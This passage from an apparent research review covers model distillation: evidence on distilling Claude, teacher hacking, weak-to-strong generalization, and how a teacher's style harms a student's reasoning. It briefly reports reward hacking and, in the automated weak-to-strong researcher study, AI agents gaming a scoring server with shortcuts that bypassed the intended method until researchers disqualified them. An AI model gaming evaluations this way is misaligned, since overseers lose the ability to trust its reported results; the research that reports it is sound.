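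A student model that is already good may gain nothing from training on a teacher's answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.4% on a set of contest mathematics problems before training on a larger Qwen model's answers and 67.8% afterwards. Training on the same teacher's answers with the reasoning removed lowered the score to 31.4%. Including the teacher's reasoning can therefore matter much more than including its probabilities.

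It therefore matters how much of Claude's reasoning the companies obtained. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had prompted Claude to write out reasoning for completed answers, and that Moonshot had tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Sokhansanj (2026) wrote in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that there was no evidence of anyone obtaining full hidden reasoning or token probabilities. Lambert, however, believes that developers did get reasoning text from American models. He thinks this explains why some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, though they could also have learned to do so from Claude's answers on public web pages.

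Analysts have also compared the words and phrases that different models overuse. Epoch AI said this evidence could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but was unsure how much weight to give it. At most, shared phrases help identify the teacher model, without showing how much of its skill the student learned along with its style.

### Where the outputs enter training

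Lambert thinks the outputs' contribution is modest, mainly because they enter at an early stage, before most of the work on reasoning. A developer starts with a base model and collects prompts in a new area, such as advanced physics. A stronger model answers them, and the developer trains the base model on those answers, either by fine-tuning or in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected text. Fine-tuning sets have typically contained on the order of a million prompts, and Lambert notes that finding good prompts is now often harder than getting answers to them.

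After this training, the model begins to attempt problems in a useful way, but many of the attempts fail. The developer then has the model generate more answers, keeps the good ones and trains on them. A long period of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model must learn from its own attempts. A collection of Claude's answers cannot replace these attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power used at this stage.

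Claude could still help by grading the attempts, and Anthropic said DeepSeek had used it this way. Lambert doubts that this had much effect, because DeepSeek's sample was small, grades from models are unreliable, and using the strongest models as graders throughout a training run would cost too much.

*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same argument more forcefully. It argues that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and that the hard part for developers is building varied tasks and reliable checks. Another model's outputs are a cheap way to get started, but DeepSeek had already trained a large model to reason well without them. Developers could also pay human experts to write solutions, as American companies do.

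Early training on another model's traces may matter more than its share of the training suggests, since reinforcement learning did little for Raoof and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model until they had trained it on such traces. Large base models depend less on this help. Developers who do need a teacher model don't have to use Claude, since weaker models with public weights often teach better. American companies can also be the ones using Chinese models' outputs. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, which is American, had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

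The effect of losing access to Claude therefore depends on what a company would use instead. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, concludes from its author's visits to most of the leading Chinese labs that independent ones such as Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they lack good data. China has few companies that sell expert-written training data, and one lab found the quality poor. Labs inside large technology companies can draw on data from the parent company's other products. The blog's author expects a cutoff to hurt the independent labs most, but only temporarily, because a data industry could grow once there was demand for it.

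Sokhansanj cites DeepSeek as a reason for doubt, because its models are among China's strongest even though Anthropic attributed by far the fewest exchanges to it. That comparison covers only the use of Claude that Anthropic detected, and DeepSeek may have used other American models much more, as the US agencies allege.

### Making up for less computing power

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked whether distillation could let developers keep up with the leading companies using a tenth of the computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) combined. Better algorithms would not close such a gap if both sides used them, but copying a stronger model's outputs mainly helps the developer that is behind.

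Epoch AI estimates that distillation could reduce the computing power needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A threefold saving, for example, would shrink a tenfold disadvantage in computing power to a little over threefold.

The evidence for the estimate is thin. Training Qwen models on R1's outputs appeared to cut the pretraining compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on a graduate-level science test, and by a factor of a hundred or more on MATH. A gap that large suggests that neither test is a good guide to general ability. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.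 The Olmo figure measures savings in training text and the OpenAI figure measures savings in parameters, and it is unclear how either translates into computing power.

OpenAI also had full access to its own teacher model, while a company collecting Claude's text does not have full access to Claude. Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers targeted and worse elsewhere, and that leading companies could keep their best models to themselves. Developers would still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning.

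### Measuring the contribution

A direct test would be to train copies of the same base model with and without Claude's outputs, keeping everything else the same. A third copy should get an equal amount of text from another source, such as a model with public weights, in place of Claude's outputs. Comparing the Claude-trained copy with the one given no extra data would show what the extra data contributed, and comparing it with the third copy would show what Claude's outputs contributed beyond those of the other source. All three copies would have to go through the same filtering and reinforcement learning, because an early advantage could shrink or grow during those stages. The experimenters should include test tasks unlike the training prompts and repeat the runs to measure chance variation.

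*The Distillation Game* and *DistillGuard* contain small versions of the comparison, with student models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. No company or government appears to have published one for a leading open-weight model. The accused companies have the necessary models and training data but little reason to publish a result that would confirm the accusation. Sokhansanj proposes that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation investigate whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities, and whether models that anyone can already download would give the same improvement.

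## Students that copy their teacher's mistakes

In Stanton and colleagues' experiment with image classifiers, a student became less accurate as it agreed more closely with its teacher. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues looked for a similar effect in language models in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (2025), and called it teacher hacking. They took the name from reward hacking, in which a model trained to get high scores from an imperfect judge learns to exploit the judge's errors. The teacher in distillation is also imperfect, because it only approximates the writing or correct answers that the trainer wants.

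### A student that overshoots the truth

Suppose three possible next words have true probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The teacher gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so it overrates the first word and underrates the second. The student starts at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and training moves it in a straight line towards the teacher's probabilities.

| Stage | Student's probabilities | KL(teacher ‖ student) | KL(truth ‖ student) |
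|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.097 | 0.023 |
| Halfway | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.027 | 0 |
| End | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0 | 0.029 |

The student gets closer to the teacher throughout training. Halfway along, it matches the truth exactly, and after that it learns only the teacher's error. It ends up slightly further from the truth than it began.

To see where the turn comes, write r for the truth, q for the teacher, p for the student and H for entropy. Then

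$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+H(q)-H(r)+\sum_k\big(q(k)-r(k)\big)\log p(k).$$

The two entropies stay the same during training. The sum at the end grows when the student raises the probability of words the teacher overrates or lowers the probability of words it underrates, so it tracks how much of the teacher's error the student has copied. In the first half of the example, the distance to the teacher falls by 0.070 and the sum rises by 0.047, which leaves the student closer to the truth. In the second half, the distance falls by only 0.027 and the sum rises by 0.056, so the student moves away from the truth. Teacher hacking starts when the sum begins to rise faster than the distance to the teacher falls.

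### An experiment with an oracle

Nobody knows the true probabilities behind human writing, so Tiapkin and colleagues treated the probabilities of a third model, the oracle, as the true ones. The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. The teachers and students were smaller T5 models. In the main experiment, the teacher had 800 million parameters and the student had 250 million.

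The prompts came from real datasets for summarising news articles, translating from English to German, and following varied written instructions. The oracle answered between 25,000 and 100,000 prompts per task, and the researchers fine-tuned both the teacher and the student on its answers. The teacher learned to imitate the oracle, but imperfectly. The student then learned only from the teacher, on 200,000 to 500,000 prompts, by matching the teacher's full probability distribution at each token.

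They then measured two KL divergences on prompts held back from training, one between the teacher and the student and the other between the oracle and the student, each summed over a whole answer. In teacher hacking, the first falls while the second rises, whereas in ordinary overfitting both rise.

In the first test, the teacher answered each prompt once and the student trained on those answers for 50 passes. On the summarising task, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The effect was modest, with the plotted distance from the oracle staying between about 18.8 and 19.8, and it took many passes to appear. That distance was stable over the first one to three passes, so using each answer only once or twice would probably have avoided the problem in this setting.

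The same thing happened with the other two tasks and with two other loss functions. The results for different model sizes are less consistent. When a 250-million-parameter teacher trained a 77-million-parameter student, the distance to the teacher stopped falling while the distance to the oracle rose. Tiapkin and colleagues count this as teacher hacking, although their definition requires the distance to the teacher to keep falling. When the 800-million-parameter teacher trained the smallest student, the distance to the teacher rose slightly as well, which is ordinary overfitting.

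### Fixed answers and fresh ones

Tiapkin and colleagues then repeated the training with new answers on every pass, written by either the teacher or the current version of the student. Both distances now kept falling, and on the summarising task the distance to the oracle reached about 17. Training on fixed answers gave the lowest training loss but the worst student, because the student could keep fitting answers it had already seen. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes a different kind of hacking that can occur when the student writes its own answers.

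The experiment also revealed a warning sign of teacher hacking in the curve of the student's distance to the teacher. With fresh answers, the curve was a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, which means that every doubling of the training reduced the distance by about the same percentage. With fixed answers, the curve left this line at around the time teacher hacking began. Checking for this requires the teacher's probabilities but not an oracle. A trainer with black-box access can estimate only the cross-entropy on the teacher's text, which includes the teacher's entropy, an unknown constant that bends the line even when nothing is wrong. Ordinary overfitting can bend it too, so a bend is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove teacher hacking.

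Variety in the prompts also mattered. The researchers kept the total number of answers the same but used half as many prompts with two answers each, or a fifth as many with five each. The distance to the oracle increased, but the training loss and the distance to the teacher hardly changed, so those two measures alone would not have revealed the damage. Less varied prompts also did harm in the instruction task but made almost no difference in translation, perhaps because the short sentences in that task had little variety to begin with.

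Keeping all the prompts and collecting two or three answers to each helped on all three tasks, as did mixing the two kinds of data. When the student wrote 10% of the training batches afresh, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% the hacking disappeared. If a trainer can collect only a fixed number of answers, new prompts are generally more useful than extra answers to old ones.

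### Why fresh answers help

You would not predict this from the three-word example, where more output from the teacher gives the student a more exact estimate of the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the student copies the error more exactly.

The students in the experiment, however, were still far from matching their teacher. The teacher was larger and had learned more from the oracle, so much of what the students still had to learn from it was correct. In terms of the equation, the distance to the teacher could keep falling faster than the students picked up errors.

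Repeating a fixed set of answers interferes with this. Even when the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities, it gets them only for the half-finished sentences in those answers. After many passes, it can lower its loss by memorising those probabilities, which does little for its predictions elsewhere and may make them worse. Fresh answers keep supplying new half-finished sentences, so the student has to learn patterns that hold across many of them, and the teacher got many of those patterns from the oracle. The results on prompt variety fit this explanation, though Tiapkin and colleagues did not separately measure what the student had memorised.

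Fresh answers do not remove the teacher's errors, and with enough training the student should learn them too. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found evidence of this when they distilled models of up to 12.6 billion parameters on web text. A student larger than its teacher could predict real text better than the teacher, but only while distillation data was limited. With more data, its loss drifted back towards the teacher's. They also found that distillation cannot beat ordinary training on real text once both have enough data.

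### Strong students with weak teachers

A teacher's errors matter most when the student is capable of doing better. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied this case because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much stronger base model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the strong model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their main measure was the share of the gap that the student closed:

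$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 70%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 yes-or-no language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the weakest teachers but over 40% when teacher and student were close in strength. When predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

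The students also copied some of the teacher's mistakes. They often agreed with the teacher on more examples than the teacher got right, so some of that agreement had to be on wrong answers. On the preference task, when the student was much stronger than the teacher, the student's accuracy on the correct labels rose and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had not seen any example twice, so the drop came from training on new labels, not from memorising repeated examples, as can happen with fixed data. Burns and colleagues expected that an unlimited supply of new labels would lead to perfect imitation. More output from a teacher can therefore hurt a student that has already passed it, even though it can help one that is still behind.

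### Stopping early and trusting the student

One remedy is to stop training when the student's accuracy peaks. When Burns and colleagues used correct labels to choose the stopping point, students recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the preference task and 15 points more on the language tasks. They called this cheating, since a trainer who had correct labels would not need the weak teacher. When they used the teacher's labels instead, students recovered 10 points less on the language tasks.

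Their other remedy needs no correct labels. It adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own answer, even when the teacher disagrees. For a yes-or-no question, the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,p)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat p,p),$$

where CE is the cross-entropy, y is the teacher's label, p is the student's probability of "yes", and p̂ is the student's answer rounded to a definite 1 or 0. This is the same as training on a blend of the two answers. If the teacher's label is a definite "no", the student leans towards "yes" and α is 0.75, the blended target is a 75% chance of "yes", and the student keeps its answer. With α at 0.25, the target is 25% and training pushes the student over to the teacher's side.

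With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the confidence term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It mainly reduced the student's agreement with the teacher's wrong answers. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, the term also cut the gain from using correct labels to decide when to stop training from 15 points to about 5, which suggests that it prevented much of the same overfitting.

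The method relies on the student's own predictions being right more often than the teacher's labels. This is less likely for smaller students, and the method slightly lowered their scores. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) also concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that making a student's predictions more confident can help it surpass its teacher.

Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might make the problem look easier than it is. Larger students agreed less with their teacher's errors than smaller ones did, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for a large model to predict. A future model trained on much human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so could more easily learn to repeat them.

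### Later work on weak teachers

In mathematics, it helps to train the student only on questions the teacher answers consistently. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to teach the 70-billion-parameter version. They had the teacher answer each question ten times and kept the question if enough of the answers agreed. This filtering raised the student's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 75.2% to 80.3%.

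Stricter filtering removed more wrong answers, but past a certain point the student got worse. The teacher's answers are least consistent on hard questions, so the strictest filter reduced the average difficulty of the training set from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. It also cut the share of questions about counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. Shi and colleagues therefore had the improved student answer the discarded questions, added its consistent answers to the training set and trained the original strong model again, which raised accuracy to 81.5%.

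The share of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling that was recovered reportedly rose from 7% to 99% and then to 121%. These increases look dramatic partly because the gap was small. Judging by the scores, it was less than six points, so 121% means beating the ceiling by about one point.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies the rise and fall in linear models simple enough to solve exactly. The teacher and student are equally capable, and the student trains until it fits the teacher's labels perfectly. It can still beat the teacher if it has enough labels to learn enough of the real pattern, but not so many that it also learns the teacher's noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi read Busbridge and colleagues' results as the first evidence of the same upper limit on the number of labels in large language models.

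Early stopping works in a similar way, because a student can learn the real pattern before it learns the noise. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that this can happen in a simple neural network, though in its setting the student can sometimes beat the teacher without stopping early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds that the best stopping time depends on what the student is learning, so the best time for one part of a task may be wrong for another. Even with the best stopping time, the student can't recover a part of the pattern that the teacher couldn't represent.

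### Working without correct answers

Tiapkin and colleagues could plot the distance to the truth only because they used Flan-T5-XL as the ground truth. Any mistakes that Flan-T5-XL makes therefore count as correct, so a greater distance from it does not necessarily mean worse summaries. The experiment also does not show how often teacher hacking happens in commercial models, which are far larger and learn from teachers with different faults.

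A trainer without an oracle can test for teacher hacking with a set of trusted human answers held back from training. The student's cross-entropy on those answers rises and falls with the KL divergence between the true distribution and the student's. If the cross-entropy rises while the student is still getting closer to the teacher, the student is moving away from the way those people write. This could be a harmless change of style, so for mathematics or code it is safer to check whether the student's answers are correct.

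The test requires trusted answers, and weak-to-strong research is meant to prepare for the situation where nobody can supply them. Even the best recent results on weak teachers depended on correct labels during the search for a method. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first had two people spend seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chatbot preferences. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, recovered 23% of the gap. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, which found a method that recovered 97% in five days at a cost of about $18,000.

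Like the confidence term, several of the agents' methods used the student's existing knowledge. One method estimated the reliability of each teacher label and combined the label with the student's own guess, which recovered 78% of the gap. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against correct labels, and they also found ways to score well without the teacher. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries.

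Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports testing the two best methods on other tasks. The best one recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding without further design changes. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, the score rose by half a point, which could have been due to chance.

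## Chat answers that weaken a student's mathematics

Fine-tuning on another model's text can damage a skill that the text hardly involves. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned chat models on other models' answers to the Alpaca prompts, which are mostly everyday requests. The students could generally still follow instructions and answer factual questions, but some became much worse at long mathematical problems, even when the teacher was stronger than the student.

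### Where the scores fell

The students included several Qwen models, a Llama model and DeepSeek-V3.1. Unlike the base model behind Alpaca, they had already been through instruction training. The researchers trained them with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. They then tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: IFEval (which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit), MMLU, MATH-500 (a selection of contest problems from MATH) and a set of Olympiad problems.

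Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly held steady. Scores on MATH-500 and the Olympiad problems fell sharply for some pairs of teacher and student and slightly for others. A score near 50% on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the small differences could be due to chance. Removing the few mathematics problems from the Alpaca prompts did not change the result, so the students had not simply learned bad mathematics from the teacher's examples.

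An MMLU answer is a single token, while problems in the two mathematics tests usually require a long solution. Within MATH-500, accuracy fell most on the hardest problems. Small weaknesses have a larger effect in long solutions. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake makes the solution wrong, it gets 61% of 50-step solutions right. At 98% per step, it gets only 36% right. Many kinds of damage could therefore produce this pattern, and the researchers tested four explanations.

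### Four explanations

A student might imitate its teacher's general level of ability. Even chat answers give some indication of how capable their writer is, so a student could fit a weak teacher's answers better by becoming less capable itself. Weak teachers did tend to do more damage, though much of that trend came from the Llama models. But Qwen students also got worse after training on answers from the stronger models Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and a line fitted to the results predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good.

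The student's perplexity on the teacher's text only weakly predicted the damage. Lists of numbers written by a teacher had higher perplexity than the same teacher's chat answers, yet they did much less harm. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that improbable text does the harm because it causes large changes to the weights.

Other experiments suggest a larger role for improbable text. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) had GPT-4 answer algebra questions and then paraphrase its answers in wording to which a Mistral student assigned a lower probability. The student scored 30.1% after training on the original answers and 23.1% after training on the paraphrases. The paraphrases kept the meaning but changed the style, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. It also measured how well the student learned algebra, not whether it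 lost other skills.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 answers in which Claude reasoned from a particular philosophical outlook. The student's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, fell from 70% to 48%. It scored 63.3% when the loss excluded the 5% of tokens to which the student had assigned the lowest probability. A few very improbable tokens may therefore cause much of the damage, and a text's average perplexity would not reveal them. Excluding these tokens helped less when all the weights were trained, raising the score from 50.5% to 56.6%.

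The third explanation is that fine-tuning on another model's text disturbs the weights more or less at random. To test this, the researchers trained students on an equal mix of their own answers, labelled mode A, and the teacher's answers, labelled mode B. Random damage should have made the students worse in both modes, but they got worse only in mode B. The one exception was a 70-billion-parameter Llama student, which got worse in both modes when the researchers trained all its weights instead of using LoRA. They suggested that this student could not easily tell its own writing from that of its teacher, a smaller Llama model, but they could not say why this mattered only when they trained all the weights.

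The researchers favoured the fourth explanation, that the student adopts a style of reasoning it is bad at using. By style they meant a model's habits in solving a problem, including its phrases, notation, order of steps and checks. A model trained by reinforcement learning has practised solving problems in its own style, not another model's. Qwen models, for example, normally write mathematics in LaTeX, a notation for formulas, and structure their answers with headings and lists, but they stopped doing so after training on Llama's chat answers.

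If style is the cause, pushing a student back towards its old style should help. When a damaged Qwen student's solutions began with text it had written before the training, it improved much faster than Llama models given the same openings, so the openings did more than give away part of the solution.

Another method was to put examples of the teacher's writing before each training prompt and remove them for the test, so that the student would learn to write like the teacher only when the examples were present. This reduced the damage for DeepSeek and the largest Qwen student, but less for the Llama student and the smallest Qwen. Examples in Qwen's style never prevented the damage.

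A change in style does not always do much harm to a student's mathematics. The researchers had students write answers as a pirate would, then trained them on those answers without the pirate instruction. This did little or no harm to their mathematics, perhaps because pirate talk leaves the order of steps and the checking intact. If so, the harm from chat answers would depend on whether they change such habits, but the experiments did not measure those habits separately from the wording.

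### Correct answers in the wrong style

A mathematical model shows how fitting style alone can cause errors. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, considered a simple classifier that can express each of two answers in several ways, and a teacher that is always right but prefers certain wordings. For a given prompt, the model picks the wording with the highest score. Suppose the answers are "yes" and "no", and write

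$$D=(s_{\text{yes}}-s_{\text{no}})+(m_{\text{yes}}-m_{\text{no}}).$$

Here s is an answer's average score over all its wordings, and m is how far its best wording scores above that average. The model answers "yes" when D is positive. If "yes" averages 2.0, "no" averages 1.5, and all wordings of each answer score the same, D is 0.5. Now suppose training raises one wording of "no" to 0.8 above its average and one wording of "yes" to only 0.1 above. D becomes −0.2, and the model answers "no", although the average scores have not changed.

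The preference can spread from one task to another. In this model, fitting the teacher strengthens the favoured wording on prompts that resemble the new task's average prompt, which may include some prompts from an old task. Liang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a student that has mastered the old task begins to make mistakes on it. Reinforcement learning that rewards every correct wording equally does not create this preference, and in their model accuracy stays perfect.

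The proof covers only a limited period of training and answers that are one token long. MMLU answers are also one token long, and real students mostly kept their MMLU scores, so this mechanism may not explain the damage to their mathematics. The proof does show that a student can start making mistakes even if its teacher makes none.

### How deep the damage goes

The researchers next trained damaged students on chat answers that the same students had written before training on the teacher's text. A small number of these answers, though unrelated to the benchmarks, usually restored the lost performance quickly. A few everyday chat answers can't teach a model Olympiad mathematics from scratch, so the ability must have survived, and the teacher's text must mainly have changed how the student approached the problems. The researchers therefore called the change shallow.

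Recovery was not always complete. When all the weights had been trained, a Qwen student recovered fully but the 70-billion-parameter Llama did not. The gap between a damaged student and the original model narrowed but did not close when the student could try each Olympiad problem up to 64 times and any correct attempt counted as solving it. Reinforcement learning often helped too, but not consistently.

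*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* also reports that fine-tuning a student on text it didn't write substantially changes its internal representations as well as its outputs. The change may therefore go beyond wording, although even a large internal change can be easy to reverse.

Some measured losses might come from stopping training too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that students trained on long reasoning could get worse outside the training subject, then improve again with more training. Whether they recovered depended on the data and the student's initial ability.

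A student can also score lower because it fails to finish its answers. In one of de la Fuente and Conmy's runs, the Qwen model gave a readable final answer to about 98% of the science questions before training on Claude's text and 71% afterwards. Allowing longer answers did not help. The model was also less accurate on the questions it did finish, so unfinished answers explain only part of the drop.

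### An agent that copied its expert's plans

Imitation can teach a student useful methods and still make it less successful. Yu, Bi and colleagues studied this in *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (September 2026) with agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, tools and automatic checks. Yu and colleagues used an automatic search to revise the harness for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven office tasks, including payroll auditing and website management.

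They then fine-tuned Qwen on successful runs by an expert, Gemini 3.1 Pro, mixed with some of Qwen's own. They did this separately with the original harness and with the revised one.

| Harness | Qwen before imitation | Qwen after imitation | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.2% | 35.5% | 84.4% |
| Revised for Qwen | 78.0% | 63.1% | 93.6% |

These are average success rates. With the revised harness, imitation lowered Qwen's success rate on all seven tasks, by 4 to 30 points, even though Gemini used that harness better than Qwen did.

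Qwen did learn from Gemini. After imitation, it used the revised instructions' recipes for multi-step calculations in 76.1% of its runs, up from 30.8%. But planning problems, such as skipping a necessary subtask or endlessly revising a plan, rose from 1.1% to 14.6% of its failures.

Before imitation training, Qwen completed one payroll task in all three attempts, taking 14 to 20 steps. After the training, it worked out the correct figures but then opened the same view 29 times and reread the instructions about 20 times. It never submitted the result and scored zero after 78 steps.

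Yu and colleagues concluded that Qwen had copied a style of planning that it could not carry out. With the original harness, planning problems rose almost as much, from 0.9% to 11.5% of failures. But nobody had tailored that harness to Qwen's behavior, so training had less of a match to disrupt, and the benefit of learning from Gemini outweighed the harm.

Planning probably accounts for only part of the loss. The percentages are shares of failed runs, and failed runs became more common. If about 37% of runs failed after imitation, planning problems account for roughly 5 of the 15 points lost. The share of failures caused by missing knowledge fell only slightly, from 46.2% to 44.5%, so these failures must also have become more common overall. A language model classified the failures, so these shares are somewhat uncertain. The best evidence that Qwen learned something useful is its greater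 use of the recipes.

A Gemma student showed the same reversal on website tasks, falling from 55.6% to 41.1%. When asked for the number of approved reviews on a site, the original model filtered the list and found the correct total, 346. After imitating Gemini, it skipped the filter and gave the total for all reviews, 351. Gemini's short, direct style did not help a model that still needed the filtering step. Having Gemini rewrite only the faulty step in Qwen's own failed runs avoided the damage and gave a success rate of 79.7%.

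### Rewriting the teacher's text

If an unfamiliar style causes the damage, putting the teacher's content into the student's own style should reduce it. In an early version of this method, Ren and colleagues had a Mistral student rewrite human-written solutions in its own words, then trained it on the rewrites with correct final answers. It scored 51.0% on school mathematics problems, compared with 43.4% after training on the originals. However, the student can introduce mistakes when rewriting, and only 24% of its rewrites of harder algebra solutions passed the final-answer check.

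They also started from the student's own answers and had GPT-4 correct only the errors. Training on these corrected answers worked slightly better on algebra than training on GPT-4's complete answers (31.4% versus 30.2%), but a little worse on school mathematics (56.2% versus 59.7%).

De la Fuente and Conmy had different models rewrite the same GPT-4.1 answers to advice questions, then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student on each version. Before training, the student scored about 73% on GPQA. After training on its own rewrites it scored 67.2%, and on rewrites by a larger Qwen model 67.5%. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 led to scores between 57.1% and 60.4%. The score fell further the more improbable the student found the text, which again makes style and improbability hard to separate. On MATH, however, all the versions lowered the score by more similar amounts, so part of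 the loss did not depend on which model did the rewriting.

In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the teacher and student models take turns writing each solution. The student writes connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher writes the parts that solve the problem. Each model writes up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cuts the passage where it changes from one kind of text to the other. The student then writes the final answer.

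The test used programming problems, with GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, as the teacher and Qwen3-8B as the student. OJBench, like LiveCodeBench, is a programming benchmark.

| Who wrote the training text | LiveCodeBench | OJBench | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.1 | 18.8 | 76.7 |
| Teacher only | 41.3 | 8.7 | 76.9 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's final answer | 47.9 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
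| Student's reasoning, teacher's final answer | 35.3 | 14.0 | 74.8 |
| Student, after seeing the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 | 72.0 |
| Half the solutions by each | 45.5 | 11.9 | 75.2 |
| Taking turns within each solution | 62.9 | 25.4 | 80.4 |

Taking turns was the only method in the table that improved programming, although the teacher still wrote more than three-quarters of the tokens. The student may have benefited from better solutions as well as the better style, because the two models together solved more OJBench problems than the teacher did alone when each solution was limited to 40,000 tokens.

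Training on the teacher's text alone damaged the programming skill it was meant to improve but barely changed the student's AIME 2024 score. In the chat experiments, performance instead fell on tasks far from the training subject. A student can evidently confine a new style to certain prompts, as it did with modes A and B, but these experiments don't show when this will happen.

The drop in scores persisted with up to nine passes over the data, so stopping too early is unlikely to explain it. When Huang and colleagues started from Qwen's base model instead, the teacher's text improved the scores. This helps explain why DeepSeek's distilled students gained so much from R1's traces. They started from base models, which had less skill to disrupt.

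In October 2026, Ishmam and Marino tested rewriting on an agent that uses websites (*Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*). They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GPT-5.5's successful sessions, and it reached a 29.8% success rate. GPT-5.5 then found the first mistake in each of the Qwen model's failed sessions and rewrote the reasoning, notes and actions from there.

Training on corrections in GPT-5.5's own style raised the success rate to 33.0%. When GPT-5.5 imitated examples of the student's writing, the rate rose to 41.1%. Each figure has a standard error of a little under 3 points, so the advantage of imitation is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain. When the student restyled the corrections itself, the rate was only 25.9%. Ishmam and Marino suggest that the student's restyling can undermine the reasoning, much as Ren and colleagues' student introduced errors into algebra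 solutions.

They also measured the student's perplexity on the teacher's text. It could be up to ten times higher on the teacher's reasoning than on the student's own, while the teacher's actions were much closer to what the student would have written. The actions made up only a few percent of the training loss, so ordinary fine-tuning mostly trained the student to imitate how GPT-5.5 explained its decisions rather than which buttons it clicked.

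A trainer can also teach a model to do the rewriting. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) reports that a rewriter trained by reinforcement learning produced more usable rewrites than one given a fixed instruction, and that students trained on its rewrites forgot less. However, *Imprinting* (2026) found that some of a teacher's behavioural tendencies reached students even after another model had paraphrased the teacher's answers.

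### Mixing in the student's own answers

A simpler remedy leaves the teacher's text unchanged and adds answers the student wrote before training. De la Fuente and Conmy mixed 2,956 of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to general prompts with the 10,000 from Claude. After training, the student scored 68.7% on GPQA, compared with 48% without its own answers in the mixture and 70% before training. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same prompts did not help. In a single comparison, the student scored 38.9% with Sonnet's answers and 71.7% with its own, so the benefit did not come simply from adding general examples.

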